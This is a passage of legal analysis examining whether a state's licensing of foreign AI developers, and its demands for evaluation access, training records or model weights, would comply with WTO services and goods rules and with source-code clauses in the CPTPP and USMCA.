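Classification matters most in China's schedule, because data processing appears there twice. A foreign company may wholly own a subsidiary that provides data processing as a computer service. But it needs a joint venture, in which its share may not exceed 50%, to provide "on-line information and/or data processing" as a value-added telecommunications service. The telecommunications entry for cross-border supply reads "See mode 3", which suggests that a foreign supplier needs a joint venture before it can sell online. A chatbot could plausibly fall under either heading. If a panel classified it under "other computer services", China would have no commitment covering it.

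The EU and the United States tried to reduce such doubts in later WTO negotiations. The EU, then called the European Communities at the WTO, attached to its offer an "Understanding" on the scope of division 84, which it said clarified the division without modifying it. The *US Revised Services Offer* proposed adopting the UN code for computer services at the two-digit level. A commitment at that level covers the whole division, so a complainant would no longer have to find the right subheading. The offer was conditional on other members making valuable commitments in return. Neither text would bind A unless A had accepted similar terms.

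### Training for internal use and sales to foreigners

GATS may not apply to the part of a developer license that covers training. Soprana finds that an AI policy falls under GATS to the extent that it affects trade in services. A company that trains a model and uses it only in-house does not supply the model to anyone as a service.

C could still argue that GATS covers a ban on training if the training leads to a sale. The treaty's definition of supply includes "production", and training is how a developer produces the service it later sells. Training a model for internal use might also count if the company sells another service. For example, if a foreign insurer trains a model to price its own policies, an order to stop training could affect its trade in insurance.

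If the subsidiary in A trains a model for its parent company in C, C could call this a research and development service, but would gain little because the US and Chinese schedules have no entry for research and development. The EU's entry for research in the natural sciences is "Unbound" in all but five member states. C could rely only on most-favored-nation treatment.

A state might instead stop its own developer from serving foreigners, as the United States briefly did in June 2026. Such sales are trade in services, but a company abroad that loses access to the developer's model is a foreign customer, not a foreign supplier, so its home state would normally have no claim.

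Country C might have a national treatment claim against country A in two situations. First, A could let domestic developers export their services but forbid a developer owned by investors from C to do so. GATS treats a foreign-owned subsidiary as a foreign supplier, so C could complain of discrimination. Second, a company from C might operate in A and need the model to serve its customers there. If A cut off foreign companies' access to the model but not their local competitors' access, C could bring a claim, provided A had scheduled the sector in which the company works.

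GATT is stricter than GATS about exports. Its Article XI generally prohibits bans and quotas on both exports and imports of goods. A state therefore needs an exception to block exports of AI chips, but often does not need one to block foreign access to a model on its own servers.

### When goods rules apply

Chips and servers are goods, as are robots and cars that contain AI. The director-general's foreword to the WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2025) predicts that AI may create new categories of such products. Classification as goods matters for A because GATT's national treatment rule and its ban on import quotas apply to all products, so A cannot defend itself by showing that it never listed a sector.

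Model weights can count as goods or services, depending on how they are delivered. In *China—Publications*, China argued that its limits on who could import films concerned a service. The Appellate Body answered that when a film comes on physical material, such a limit "will inevitably regulate who may import goods" (quoted in Roessler, *Appellate Body Ruling in China–Publications and Audiovisual Products*). If a country allowed only licensed developers to import hard drives containing weights, the same reasoning would bring the rule under GATT. The rule might also fall under GATS, since one measure can affect both goods and services.

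WTO members have not settled whether model weights that customers download, with no physical carrier crossing the border, are goods or services. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade* calls the choice strategic because it determines which rules apply. If A's services schedule is weak, C would want to classify downloaded weights as goods. That position would be awkward if C also wanted to classify the developer's API as a computer service, because customers use the same model either way.

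The annex to the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade defines a technical regulation as a mandatory document that lays down a product's characteristics or related production methods. A rule that an imported robot's software must pass a safety test would qualify, but requiring the robot's maker to hold a license appears to fall outside the definition, because the requirement applies to the firm and the robots could be identical with or without it.

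The Appellate Body made a similar distinction in 2014, in a dispute over EU restrictions on seal products. The restrictions depended on who had hunted the seal and why, and the Appellate Body held that such conditions did not lay down product characteristics. It did not decide whether they concerned production methods, so C could still argue that the agreement covers a license for robot makers that depends on how they train their software.

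Da Fonseca Azevedo (2024) reports in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* that governments already notify AI rules to the committee that oversees the agreement, but she counts whether AI fits the agreement among the unresolved challenges. The main purpose of a notification is to inform other members that a rule exists, so it is weak evidence that the agreement covers a developer license. Staying outside the agreement would free A from the agreement's duties, but A would also lose the legal advantage that the agreement gives to rules based on international standards.

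### What coverage means for the three refusals

Coverage matters least if A refuses the developer because C has not joined the AI agreement, since C can then rely on most-favored-nation treatment. Disputing whether a chatbot is data processing would help A little. A would have to show that the refusal does not affect trade in services at all, which is implausible if the developer has paying customers in A.

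If A fears that a rival government could control the developer, the opening pages of A's schedule may help, because they can contain limits that apply to every listed sector. In the EU schedule, Spain requires prior authorization for investments by foreign governments and the companies they control. Finland requires official confirmation when foreigners acquire more than a third of the votes in a major Finnish company, and may refuse it only to protect an important national interest. An entry like Spain's could protect A if A refused to let a state-controlled developer establish a subsidiary. It would not cover the developer's online sales from C, which involve no investment in A. A could also still face a most-favored-nation complaint if it rejected companies controlled by C's government but admitted similar companies from other countries.

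Whether A's commitments cover the developer's services could decide the dispute if the developer fails a safety evaluation that domestic firms also face. If A has made no commitment on computer services, it would mainly have to show that it treats applicants from all foreign countries alike. If A has an entry like the American one, it has promised unrestricted access both online and through a subsidiary, and C can argue that the refusal breaks that promise. If A had China's schedule, the result could vary by product. C could challenge the loss of API sales as a restriction on data processing, but it would have no market access claim for a product that a panel classified as a database service.

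## When a license requirement counts as a quota or as discrimination

Suppose A's schedule covers the developer's services and lists "None" for both online sales and local subsidiaries. C can then argue that A has limited the number of suppliers, which would break the market access promise. C can also argue that A favors its own developers (national treatment) or developers from other foreign countries (most-favored-nation treatment). Refusing a license can break one of these promises without breaking the others.

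### The closed list of forbidden limits

Article XVI:2 lists six kinds of limit, and a member with a full commitment agrees not to use any of them.

| Forbidden limit | What it could look like in AI licensing |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of suppliers, through quotas, monopolies, exclusive suppliers or an economic needs test | A issues only ten licenses, or grants one only if the market needs another developer |
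| (b) Total value of transactions or assets | Foreign developers may hold at most a fifth of the sector's assets |
| (c) Number of operations or quantity of output | Licensed developers may answer only a set number of queries a year |
| (d) Number of people employed | Foreign engineers may make up at most a tenth of the workforce |
| (e) Type of legal entity or joint venture | A foreign developer must find a local partner |
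| (f) Share of foreign capital | Foreigners may own at most 49% of a licensed developer |

A limit on this list breaks the promise even if it applies equally to everyone. If A issued only ten licenses, C could complain even if A's own developers had to compete for them on the same terms.

The list does not include quality tests that any firm may pass. The WTO's *Guidelines for the Scheduling of Specific Commitments* (2001), which advise governments on drafting schedules, explain that the limits on numbers and quantities do not concern the quality of a service or the ability of its supplier. They also explain that Article XVI covers maximum limits but not minimum requirements, such as a bank's minimum capital. A could therefore require developers to protect their models from theft or pass a safety evaluation without limiting market access.

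A ceiling on training compute is harder to classify because it is a maximum. C might call it a cap on output, but a footnote to the article excludes measures that "limit inputs for the supply of services" from item (c), and compute looks more like an input.

The guidelines describe the list as exhaustive, and the panel in *US—Gambling* agreed, but the Appellate Body left the question open. If the list were not exhaustive, C could challenge licensing rules that resemble none of the six limits.

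### How a gambling ban became a quota of zero

Antigua and Barbuda complained that American law shut its betting companies out of the US market. The case ultimately concerned three federal statutes, including the Wire Act, which makes it a crime for a betting business to use wire communications to take sports bets across state or national borders. The United States had written "None" for cross-border supply in a sector that, according to the Appellate Body, included gambling. It argued that its laws contained no numbers and so could not be quotas.

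The WTO's Appellate Body rejected this defense in its April 2005 report, *United States – Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*. Item (a) refers to limits "in the form of numerical quotas", but it also covers monopolies, which GATS defines to include any that a government creates "in effect", so the Appellate Body saw no reason to insist on a particular form. It reasoned that a quota is a maximum and that zero can be one. It also relied on the 1993 version of the scheduling guidelines, which gave "nationality requirements for suppliers of services" as an example of a zero quota. The United States separately argued that public morals excused the ban.

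The ruling also covers a ban on only one means of delivery. Suppose A licenses only developers that run their models in local data centers, so that inspectors can reach the machines. That would ban online supply from abroad, even by a developer from C that had passed every safety test, and C could call the ban a zero quota.

In *A Gambling Paradox*, Regan (2007) attacks the Appellate Body's reasoning. He argues that a ban is not a quota if it applies regardless of where the supplier comes from, and the Appellate Body mostly viewed the American laws as applying that way. Irwin and Weiler (2008), in *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, add that a similar rule on goods would fall under GATT's national treatment article, so the complaint would depend on whether the rule discriminates.

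The critics have a point, because every license requirement is also a ban on unlicensed supply. If all such bans were zero quotas, a member with full commitments could not license doctors or banks without breaching them. The Appellate Body avoided that result by declining to draw a general line between quantitative and qualitative limits. A panel would probably accept a safety test that competent developers can pass, but a test that nobody can pass is closer to the gambling ban. If A required proof that a model could never help anyone build a weapon, and no known method could provide that proof, C could fairly argue that A's license requirement was really a ban on advanced AI. On Regan's view, A would still win as long as its own developers also failed the test.

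### Refusing every developer from a non-party

A rule that no company from C may hold a license looks much like the nationality requirement in the guidelines. A developer from C cannot qualify for a license by improving its models, and the number of suppliers from C is zero as long as C stays out of the AI agreement.

A's best answer is that it has not limited the number of developers, since any number may enter from states that belong to the agreement. But A made its market access promise to every WTO member, including C. Under the guidelines, a government cannot use "reciprocity or the lack of it" as a reason to give some members less than its schedule promises, even if it has an exemption from most-favored-nation treatment. A comes very close to doing this if it refuses C's developers because C has not accepted the agreement's duties.

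C would still be extending the case law. The American statutes did not single out certain foreign countries, and the guidelines state that they are not a legal interpretation of GATS. But the Appellate Body used the 1993 version as evidence of what the negotiators meant, so a panel would probably take C's argument seriously.

### How tribunals test for discrimination

National treatment and most-favored-nation treatment both require "treatment no less favourable" than a member gives to "like services and service suppliers". Article II, on most-favored-nation treatment, adds that a member must grant this treatment "immediately and unconditionally". A rule that gives C's developers equal treatment only once C signs another treaty is hard to reconcile with that phrase.

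A panel first asks whether the measure affects trade in services, which is easy to show. In the Argentine case described below, the panel did not require proof of actual trade, according to the trade-law blog post *WTO Panel Report on Argentine “Sanctions” Against Panama Tax Haven* (2015). C could therefore complain before its developer had any customers in A.

The next test is whether the services and their suppliers are alike. The WTO's Appellate Body judges this by whether they compete, and considers the service and its supplier together. It borrows criteria from disputes over goods, such as the product's characteristics and use, customers' preferences and official classifications. Two developers that sell coding assistants to the same companies would probably be alike.

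If A's rule distinguishes between suppliers only by origin, a panel may presume that the suppliers are alike, and C can skip this comparison. For example, China barred companies with foreign investment from wholesaling imported reading materials but let wholly Chinese-owned companies do it. A WTO panel did not need a detailed comparison, because Chinese and foreign wholesalers could exist that differed only in origin.

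The last step is to ask whether the measure changes the conditions of competition to the foreign supplier's disadvantage. Discrimination can be open, as when a government gives domestic broadcasters priority for radio frequencies. It can also be hidden, as in the guidelines' example of a government that requires license applicants to have lived in the country already. The rule applies to everyone, but foreigners are less likely to meet it. A would run the same risk if it demanded two years of safety records filed with its own regulator. In a dispute over banana imports, the Appellate Body agreed that the European Communities' licensing procedures put suppliers from the complaining countries at a disadvantage, and it found a breach of both promises.

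Under a footnote to Article XVII, A does not have to compensate foreign developers for "inherent competitive disadvantages" that come from being foreign, such as customers' preference for local companies. The footnote does not cover disadvantages that A's own licensing rules create.

A might also cite a passage in the guidelines under which national treatment does not extend to suppliers located in another country. Read literally, the passage would remove the developer's online sales from the comparison. But it is based on the idea that a member need not act outside its own territory, and the guidelines then apply it to subsidies for companies abroad. It would be odd to read it as canceling the national treatment commitments that members made specifically for cross-border supply.

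### Argentina's list of cooperative countries

The closest precedent for sorting developers by their governments' cooperation is a tax dispute. Argentina wanted to stop its residents from hiding money abroad, so it classified other countries as "cooperative" or "non-cooperative". Under a 2013 decree, a country counted as cooperative if it had signed an agreement to exchange tax information with Argentina or had started negotiating one.

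Eight measures then treated financial companies from non-cooperative countries worse. For instance, Argentina charged foreign lenders a 35% tax on their presumed profit from interest paid by Argentine borrowers. It presumed that 43% of the interest was profit if the lender was in a cooperative country and 100% if it was not, so lenders paid about 15% of the interest in tax in the first case and 35% in the second. Other measures affected reinsurance, access to the capital market, branch registration and foreign exchange.

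Argentina had classified Panama as non-cooperative for years, and Panama took it to the WTO. In January 2014, shortly after the WTO set up the panel, Argentina reclassified Panama as cooperative. *National Tax Regulation, Voluntary International Standards, and the GATS* (Delimatsis and Hoekman, 2018) points out that Panama had met none of the decree's conditions. The case continued even though Panama now had the better treatment it had asked for.

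In its September 2015 ruling, the panel noted that a country's place on the list formally depended on its tax rules, and that access to tax information might make suppliers from the two groups unlike. It tried to compare them but abandoned the attempt because the cooperative group included countries that shared no information. It then relied on origin to find the suppliers alike, and ruled that all eight measures broke the most-favored-nation rule.

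Panama also challenged three of the tax measures under national treatment, but the panel found no breach. The panel reasoned that foreign companies whose governments shared no tax information had an unintended advantage over Argentine companies, and that the measures only offset it.

Panama's market access claim also failed. The WTO panel held that the reinsurance rule did not "regulate service suppliers" in the sense of Article XVI:2(a). That part of the ruling does little to help A, since a developer license regulates suppliers directly.

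In 2016 the Appellate Body reversed the panel's findings on likeness. A panel can presume likeness only if origin is the exclusive basis for the distinction, and this panel had found merely that the difference was "due to origin". Without the presumption, it should have examined how the suppliers competed, but it did not. The Appellate Body therefore reversed every finding of a breach. It stressed that it had "taken no view" on whether the suppliers were in fact alike. Argentina avoided a finding of breach because the panel's reasoning was flawed, and no tribunal approved its list.

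The Appellate Body also rejected the panel's reasoning on national treatment, which matters more for AI. It held that national treatment depends on whether a measure worsens the conditions of competition for foreign suppliers, and that the government's reasons for the measure belong under the exceptions. For technical regulations on goods, the Appellate Body does consider at this stage whether a legitimate distinction explains the harm, partly because the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, unlike GATS, has no general exceptions.

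### What the case means for a list of AI states

A's rule would resemble Argentina's, but it would depend on membership of the AI agreement rather than on the exchange of tax information. C would argue that the rule distinguishes exclusively by origin.

A could respond in either of two ways the Appellate Body described. It could show that origin is not the only basis for the rule, because the rule depends on whether inspectors can check the developer, or that inspection changes how developers compete, for example because customers value it. Panama objected to the first response, arguing that governments always have some reason for separating countries, and that a reason does not change what the rule does. The Appellate Body never settled this objection. It said that even if Panama had established a distinction based exclusively on origin, the panel still had to examine Argentina's evidence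 about competition.

Panama's objection seems right for a flat ban on non-parties. The presumption would rarely apply if naming a policy reason were enough to avoid it. But avoiding the presumption would only delay matters for A, since C could still prove likeness with ordinary evidence about customers and products.

Delimatsis and Hoekman agree with the outcome of the Argentine case but not with the reasoning. They think the Appellate Body created confusion by letting the likeness of suppliers depend on how their home countries regulate them. They would have focused on the general exceptions, because the measures targeted Argentine taxpayers who evaded Argentine law. Their criticism applies more strongly to AI. If differences in home regulation could make two developers unlike, a government could avoid its most-favored-nation duty whenever foreign rules differed from its own. The Appellate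 Body limited this danger by requiring that the regulatory differences affect competition, but it did not say how large the effect must be.

A should avoid the inconsistency in Argentina's list. If A says that inspections are what matters, it should not license developers from states that have signed the AI agreement but admit no inspectors. The panel let Panama complain about discrimination against other countries, so a WTO member other than C could bring the case, even if A had licensed that member's own developers.

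### Whether different risks make developers unlike

The fair comparison is between applicants before A decides whether to license them. A might argue that licensed and unlicensed developers are not alike because only the licensed ones have shown that they are safe. That argument is circular because A's own decision creates the difference, and if that were enough, no refusal of a license could be discriminatory.

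A can still argue that the applicants pose different risks. Its best authority is the 2001 dispute over France's asbestos ban, in which the Appellate Body treated the toxicity of asbestos fibers as part of their physical properties and as likely to influence buyers. A product's danger can therefore help determine whether it is "like" another product, even though the government's wish to prevent harm does not.

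The comparison with asbestos is weaker for the risks that most concern supporters of AI licensing. Manufacturers who use asbestos have to think about their customers' health and their own liability, but a company that uses a model to draft contracts bears almost none of the risk that a stranger will use the same model to design a pathogen. If a cheaper model from C drafts contracts equally well, the company may switch, and its willingness to do so is evidence that the developers are alike.

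A would need evidence from the market, such as customers that refuse to buy from developers without outside inspection. It would also have to show that this preference would exist without the license. The argument is stronger where customers bear the risk themselves. For example, many would care whether a foreign government can read what they send to a model, and a panel may consider facts about the supplier as well as the service. If the danger is to outsiders, A has a better argument under the general exceptions, where it can defend its purpose directly.

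### Which refusal is most exposed

A is most open to legal challenge if it refuses the developer because C has not joined the agreement. C can then bring all three complaints, and A has no evidence about the developer itself to distinguish it from its competitors. A can try to use the Argentine case to contest likeness, but C can respond with evidence that customers treat the products as substitutes.

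If A fears that a rival government controls the developer, whether its rule is compatible with its trade commitments depends largely on how the rule is written. Article XVI lists fixed ceilings on foreign ownership, so such a ceiling breaches a full market access commitment however serious the danger. A rule that names C could trigger the presumption of likeness. It would be safer for A to ask every applicant, domestic or foreign, whether any foreign government can direct its work, and to decide each case on the answers. This test could still burden foreign developers more than local ones.

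The refusal based on the failed safety evaluation is the easiest to defend. A test that developers can realistically pass is not a quota, and one failure by a foreign applicant does not prove discrimination. C would have to show that the test itself gives A's developers a competitive advantage, perhaps because A designed it around their models or let them practice on the questions. If C succeeded, A's sincere concern for safety would matter only when the panel considered the exceptions. A would also raise the most-favored-nation question again if it exempted developers from member states because their home regulators had already tested them, but required the developer from C to take the test.

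## What a licensing authority may demand from applicants

A license can break trade law even if it neither caps the number of developers nor discriminates among them. GATS regulates how A handles applications, and several regional trade agreements limit what A may ask an applicant to reveal.

### Procedure under GATS Article VI

Article VI of GATS, the WTO services treaty, covers domestic regulation, including licensing. Most of its duties apply only in sectors where A has made commitments. In those sectors, A must administer its general rules in a "reasonable, objective and impartial manner". Once the developer has filed a complete application, A must decide within a reasonable period. GATS does not set a number of days. Months of testing could be reasonable for a frontier model, but A would find it hard to defend making the developer from C wait while local rivals received licenses.

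The right to a review is broader because it also applies in sectors that A never opened. If the developer asks, a court, tribunal or other procedure in A must promptly review the refusal and provide a remedy where the facts justify one. The review may take place inside the licensing agency if it is in fact objective and impartial. A need not create a new tribunal if doing so would conflict with its constitution or the nature of its legal system.

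The right to review is hardest to honor in the second refusal, because A's evidence that a rival government could control the developer may be secret. Under Article III bis, A may withhold confidential information if disclosing it would be contrary to the public interest. A could probably satisfy both articles by showing the evidence to the reviewing judges in private. If nobody outside the agency saw it, A would struggle to argue that the review was objective.

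Article VI deals less with the content of licensing requirements. Paragraph 4 instructs a WTO council to develop rules to keep these requirements from becoming unnecessary barriers to trade. The rules should ensure that criteria are objective and transparent, that requirements are "not more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service", and that licensing procedures do not in themselves restrict supply. WTO members have never agreed on a full set of such rules for services in general.

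Under the interim test in paragraph 5, C would have to show that A's requirement undermines a commitment, fails one of the criteria in paragraph 4, and "could not reasonably have been expected" of A when A made the commitment.

Under the last condition, the two sides switch their usual positions on whether AI is new. In disputes over A's schedule, A benefits from treating AI as something its negotiators never considered. Here that argument helps C, because hardly anyone in the 1990s expected governments to require a license to train neural networks. A would answer that everyone expected governments to license dangerous activities, whatever form they took. That answer seems more convincing for a basic safety test than for an unusual demand, such as handing over a complete copy of the product.

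The phrase "the quality of the service" is awkward for A because a model's ability to help a stranger build a biological weapon is not a defect in the service that an ordinary customer buys. C could argue that testing for this ability does nothing to ensure quality, while A would argue that safety is part of quality. The first refusal has a different weakness under paragraph 4. C's membership in the AI agreement is easy to verify, but it is not evidence of the developer's competence.

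A panel applying the interim test must consider international standards that A uses, but only those of organizations open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members. A could therefore cite an AI organization's standards only if the organization was open to C and every other WTO member.

### What the Reference Paper adds

Some WTO members negotiated more detailed rules among themselves. In 2021, 67 of them announced the result, the *Reference Paper on Services Domestic Regulation* (WTO, 2021), and there are now 70 participants (WTO Plurilaterals, *Services Domestic Regulation*). Shortly before the talks ended, the participants accounted for more than 90% of world services trade (OECD and WTO, 2021). India and South Africa objected to how the group planned to bring the rules into GATS, and withdrew their objections only at the 2024 ministerial conference.

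Each participant writes the new duties into its own services schedule, so they bind A only if A has added them. According to Digital Watch's *WTO members conclude negotiations on services domestic regulation*, participants apply the duties on a most-favored-nation basis, so C can benefit even if it never took part.

| Subject | What A must do | Where the duty stops |
|---|---|---|
| Timetable | Give applicants an indicative timeframe and decide complete applications within a reasonable period | The indicative timeframe is due only "to the extent practicable" |
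| Incomplete applications | Tell the developer, explain on request what is missing, and let it supply the rest | Only "to the extent practicable" |
| Fees | Charge reasonable and transparent fees that do not in themselves restrict supply | Does not cover auction payments |
| Refusals | Give reasons and explain any procedure for applying again | Reasons are due only "to the extent possible"; A may insist on a revised application |
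| Independence | Reach decisions independently of any supplier of the service | A may choose its own administrative structure |

The duty of independence would matter if A handed licensing to a self-regulatory body of AI developers, like the one under discussion in the United States, because companies that already held licenses would be deciding whether to admit a competitor. A could reduce the problem by giving the final decision to officials with no ties to the industry. The same concern arises if a local developer designs the safety test or runs it for the state.

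A's procedures must also be "adequate for applicants to demonstrate whether they meet the requirements", which matters for the third refusal, in which the developer fails a safety evaluation. If A demands proof that a model is safe but offers no test that could provide it, C has a good complaint, even if A's own developers face the same demand. A must hold any examination at reasonably frequent intervals, so it could not make the developer wait years for another attempt.

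The Reference Paper applies only in sectors where a member has made commitments and in any others the member chooses to add. Developing countries may delay applying individual duties for up to seven years. Licensing criteria must be objective and transparent, but A may decide how much weight to give each one. The paper does not require A to prove that its license is necessary or limit the information that A may request.

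The interim test in Article VI, which includes the requirement that a license be no more burdensome than necessary, lasts only until rules developed under paragraph 4 take effect. The participants negotiated the paper under that paragraph, so A could even argue that the paper has replaced the test. C has the better argument that the test still applies, because the paper's first section bars members from reading it as weakening any existing GATS duty.

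### Trade agreements that protect source code

Source code is the human-readable text of a program. Suppose that A and C have both joined a regional agreement that protects it.

One such agreement is the CPTPP, which links the United Kingdom with countries around the Pacific. Under Article 14.17, reproduced in Open Rights Group's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*, a party may not demand "the transfer of, or access to, source code" from another member's companies or citizens before it allows anyone to import, distribute, sell or use their software. The rule covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. A party may still require changes to source code so that the software complies with its laws, and the article does not affect patent requirements. It has no specific exception for regulators who want to inspect code.

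Parties could also exempt particular laws by listing them in annexes. Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, objected that governments have to decide what to exempt before they know what they will need to regulate. A government that signed before anyone proposed AI licenses may have no exemption that covers them.

The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) gives broader protection. Article 19.16, as published in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, has no mass-market limit and protects both source code and any "algorithm expressed in that source code". It defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps" for solving a problem or obtaining a result.

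Unlike the CPTPP, the USMCA has an exception that lets a regulator or court require a company to preserve source code or an algorithm and make it available "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against unauthorized disclosure. A would say that reviewing a license application is a specific examination. C would reply that requiring every applicant to hand over its code before it can sell anything makes access a condition of sale, which the article forbids.

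Public Citizen (2025) criticizes the exception as too narrow, arguing that regulators might get access only after harm has occurred and might be unable to justify an investigation without first seeing the code. This reading gives little weight to the words "inspection" and "examination", neither of which implies that anything has gone wrong. A routine inspection of one company's systems would probably qualify, but a standing order that all applicants submit their code is much less certain to.

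Public Citizen also points out that the article limits independent audits, which is a gap for an international AI agreement. The exception allows disclosure to "the regulatory body", so A could not be sure that it also allowed inspectors from an international organization or a private testing company to see the same material.

### Whether the clauses cover weights and training code

Governments drafted these articles with ordinary software in mind. Developers write source code to build and run a model, but the model's behavior depends mostly on its weights, which are learned in training. *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet* (Kushe and Mugdha, 2025) observes that digital trade chapters prohibit forced disclosure of source code but do not address model weights, safety documentation or auditability.

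There is a strong case that the CPTPP clause does not cover weights, because a file of numbers is not source code in any usual sense, even if it is more valuable than the code. C has a better argument for coverage under the USMCA, because running a model on its weights carries out a sequence of steps that produces a result. But the treaty protects only an algorithm "expressed in that source code", and the source code of a typical model describes its structure, while the weights are stored in a separate file. On the present wording, a panel would more likely exclude the weights.

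Training code is source code, but the clauses only forbid making access to it a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using *that* software, or a product containing it. If the developer trains its model in C and sells access in A, the training code never enters A's market and the model does not contain it, so A could argue that demanding the code does not breach the clauses. This argument fails if the developer trains models at its data center in A, because it uses the code there and needs A's license to do so. The USMCA would then protect the code unless the exception for regulators applied. The CPTPP probably would not, since a developer's internal training code is hardly mass-market software.

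Commentators began publicly disputing in July 2026 whether Article 19.16 of the USMCA conflicts with AI rules on incident reporting, safety documentation and transparency, according to *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026) by ICPA, a trade compliance association. As of October 18, ICPA had found no formal proposal from the three governments on source code, model weights or access to training data. The United States declined on July 1 to renew the USMCA in its current form, but the treaty remains in force and the three countries will review it annually through 2036.

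Clauses that mention AI directly do little to settle what a licensing authority may demand from applicants. *AI-Related Disciplines* (Li and Tanita, 2024) examined five agreements with dedicated AI provisions and found that none defined AI. The provisions mostly encourage cooperation and the use of international principles.

### The WTO electronic commerce agreement

The new Agreement on Electronic Commerce could have extended the same source-code rule to many more countries, but it has no article on source code. Its participants adopted the final text on March 28, 2026, at the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, and it is attached to the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026). The agreement's few licensing duties concern electronic payments and telecommunications. A party that demanded an AI developer's code would therefore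 not breach a source-code rule in this agreement, although the parties may revisit unresolved issues in later negotiations.

The WTO's *Members adopt a pathway to bring E‑Commerce Agreement into force* (2026) reported 66 participants, which account for about 70% of global trade. There are now 67. The United States pressed for the talks in 2017 but did not join the agreement (Kanth, *MC14*, 2026).

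The participants failed to obtain the consensus needed to add the agreement to the WTO's rules, so they decided to apply it among themselves for now, with a dispute procedure modeled on the WTO's. The agreement takes effect 30 days after the 45th acceptance. The European Union's acceptance counts once for each of its member states, so the EU and 18 others would be enough to bring it into force. Governments were still working on domestic approval in late 2026. According to Ziegler (2026), in *WTO*, Switzerland, for instance, opened a public consultation in October that runs until January 28, 2027.

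Other members dispute the agreement's status. At a WTO meeting in July 2026, the United States said that it "is not a WTO agreement", and India and Pakistan questioned whether participants could use the WTO's staff and institutions without every member's consent, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). The agreement gives C no new rights. It creates none for WTO members that have not accepted it, and it does not protect source code even for its parties.

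### The case for secrecy and the case for access

Developers spend heavily on training models, and a competitor that obtained the weights could copy the result almost for free. A company may reasonably fear that officials will pass its secrets to a local rival or store them badly. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Review* lists CCIA, which opposes forced disclosure, among the business groups that want stronger digital trade rules. Safety is another argument for secrecy, because each extra copy of a dangerous model's weights gives thieves another target, and a thief could remove the model's safeguards.

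Regulators need access because a developer's own account may be incomplete or wrong. An article on Bot Populi, a digital policy site, argues that any ban on requiring source code would threaten algorithmic accountability because so many sectors now use AI. For advanced models, source code alone would reveal little about dangerous abilities. It is more useful for regulators to query the model at length and see records of how the developer trained it. They may occasionally need the weights, for example to check whether someone who stole the model could retrain it to ignore its safeguards.

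Both arguments have merit, and they conflict mainly over who holds the copies. A regulator can run most tests while the weights stay on the developer's computers. But a regulator that requires code inspection on the developer's premises may still breach the trade clauses, because they forbid requiring "access" as well as transfer.

### One application with three demands

Suppose A's licensing authority asks the developer from C for evaluation access, training records and a copy of its model weights.

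Evaluation access is the legally safest demand. Officials send prompts to the model on the developer's servers and study its answers, perhaps with some safeguards turned off. They don't see the source code or the model's internal computations. The licensing authority should still use published criteria and give every applicant comparable tests.

Whether a licensing authority can safely demand training records depends on what they contain. The authority can ask how much compute the developer used, where the data came from, what incidents occurred and how the company protects its model from theft, because these are facts about the developer's conduct. The demand becomes legally doubtful if the records include training scripts or a detailed description of an algorithm that the USMCA protects. The authority could ask for a summary first and request the code itself only in a specific inspection.

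Demanding a copy of the weights carries the most risk. The source-code clauses probably do not cover weights, but no treaty text settles the point. C could also argue under the interim test in Article VI that demanding a copy is more burdensome than necessary if A could get the same answers through evaluation access. A would have a better case if it explained which of its tests requires the weights, ran that test on a secure computer under the developer's control, and kept no copy.

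Governments could settle most of these doubts by agreeing on a short interpretation. ICPA lists a USMCA side letter on source code and model weights among the possible changes. The CPTPP countries could do something similar when they update their digital chapter, which PECC (2025) recommends expanding to cover AI governance. Kushe and Mugdha suggest clarifying that source-code rules do not stop a government from requiring information on the security architecture of AI infrastructure.

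For developer licensing, the text would need to state whether "source code" and "algorithm" include model weights and training code. It should also state that a "specific examination" includes reviewing a license application, and that approved outside evaluators and international inspectors may take part if they are bound by the same duty of confidentiality. Developers might be more willing to accept this if the text also protected weights from any other compulsory disclosure and required regulators to delete their copies after testing.

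## Whether a safety purpose can justify a restriction

Even if C proves that the refusal broke a market access or non-discrimination promise, A can still win under the general exceptions in Article XIV of GATS and Article XX of GATT. Trager and colleagues predict that AI controls would qualify if they are effective and follow agreed standards. Governments that have tried this defense have often lost, though usually because of flaws that a careful licensing authority could avoid.

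### The listed purposes and the order of analysis

A state can rely only on the purposes that the articles list, and the two lists differ slightly. These are the most relevant entries:

| Purpose | Services (GATS XIV) | Goods (GATT XX) | AI risk that might fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public morals | Yes | Yes | A chatbot that sexually exploits children |
| Public order | Yes | No | Cyberattacks that shut down power grids |
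| Human, animal or plant life or health | Yes | Yes | Help with making a biological weapon |
| Compliance with other lawful rules | Yes, including safety and privacy laws | Yes, including customs and patent laws | A developer that ignores A's privacy law |
| Conserving exhaustible natural resources | No | Yes | None obvious |

A's best defence is probably the exception for life and health. It lacks the footnote that limits the public order exception to a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. The compliance exception mentions safety, but it covers only measures that enforce laws consistent with GATS. If C challenges the licensing law itself, A cannot defend that law as a way of enforcing itself.

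A panel first asks whether A designed the measure for a listed purpose and whether the measure is necessary to achieve it. If both are true, the panel turns to the article's opening clause, which forbids applying the measure as disguised protection or in a way that causes "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries where similar conditions prevail. A necessary measure can therefore still fail because of how officials apply it.

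### How a panel decides what is necessary

The WTO's Appellate Body explained the necessity test for services in its 2005 *US—Gambling* report. A panel weighs the importance of the interest at stake, how much the measure contributes to it and how much the measure restricts trade, then compares the measure with less restrictive alternatives. The measure must be much closer to indispensable than to merely helpful. The panel considers the state's own opinion of the measure as evidence but does not have to accept it.

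A has to make an initial case that its measure is necessary, but it does not have to rule out every conceivable alternative. C must propose an alternative, and A must then show why it is not reasonably available, for example because it is merely theoretical, would cost too much or faces serious technical difficulties.

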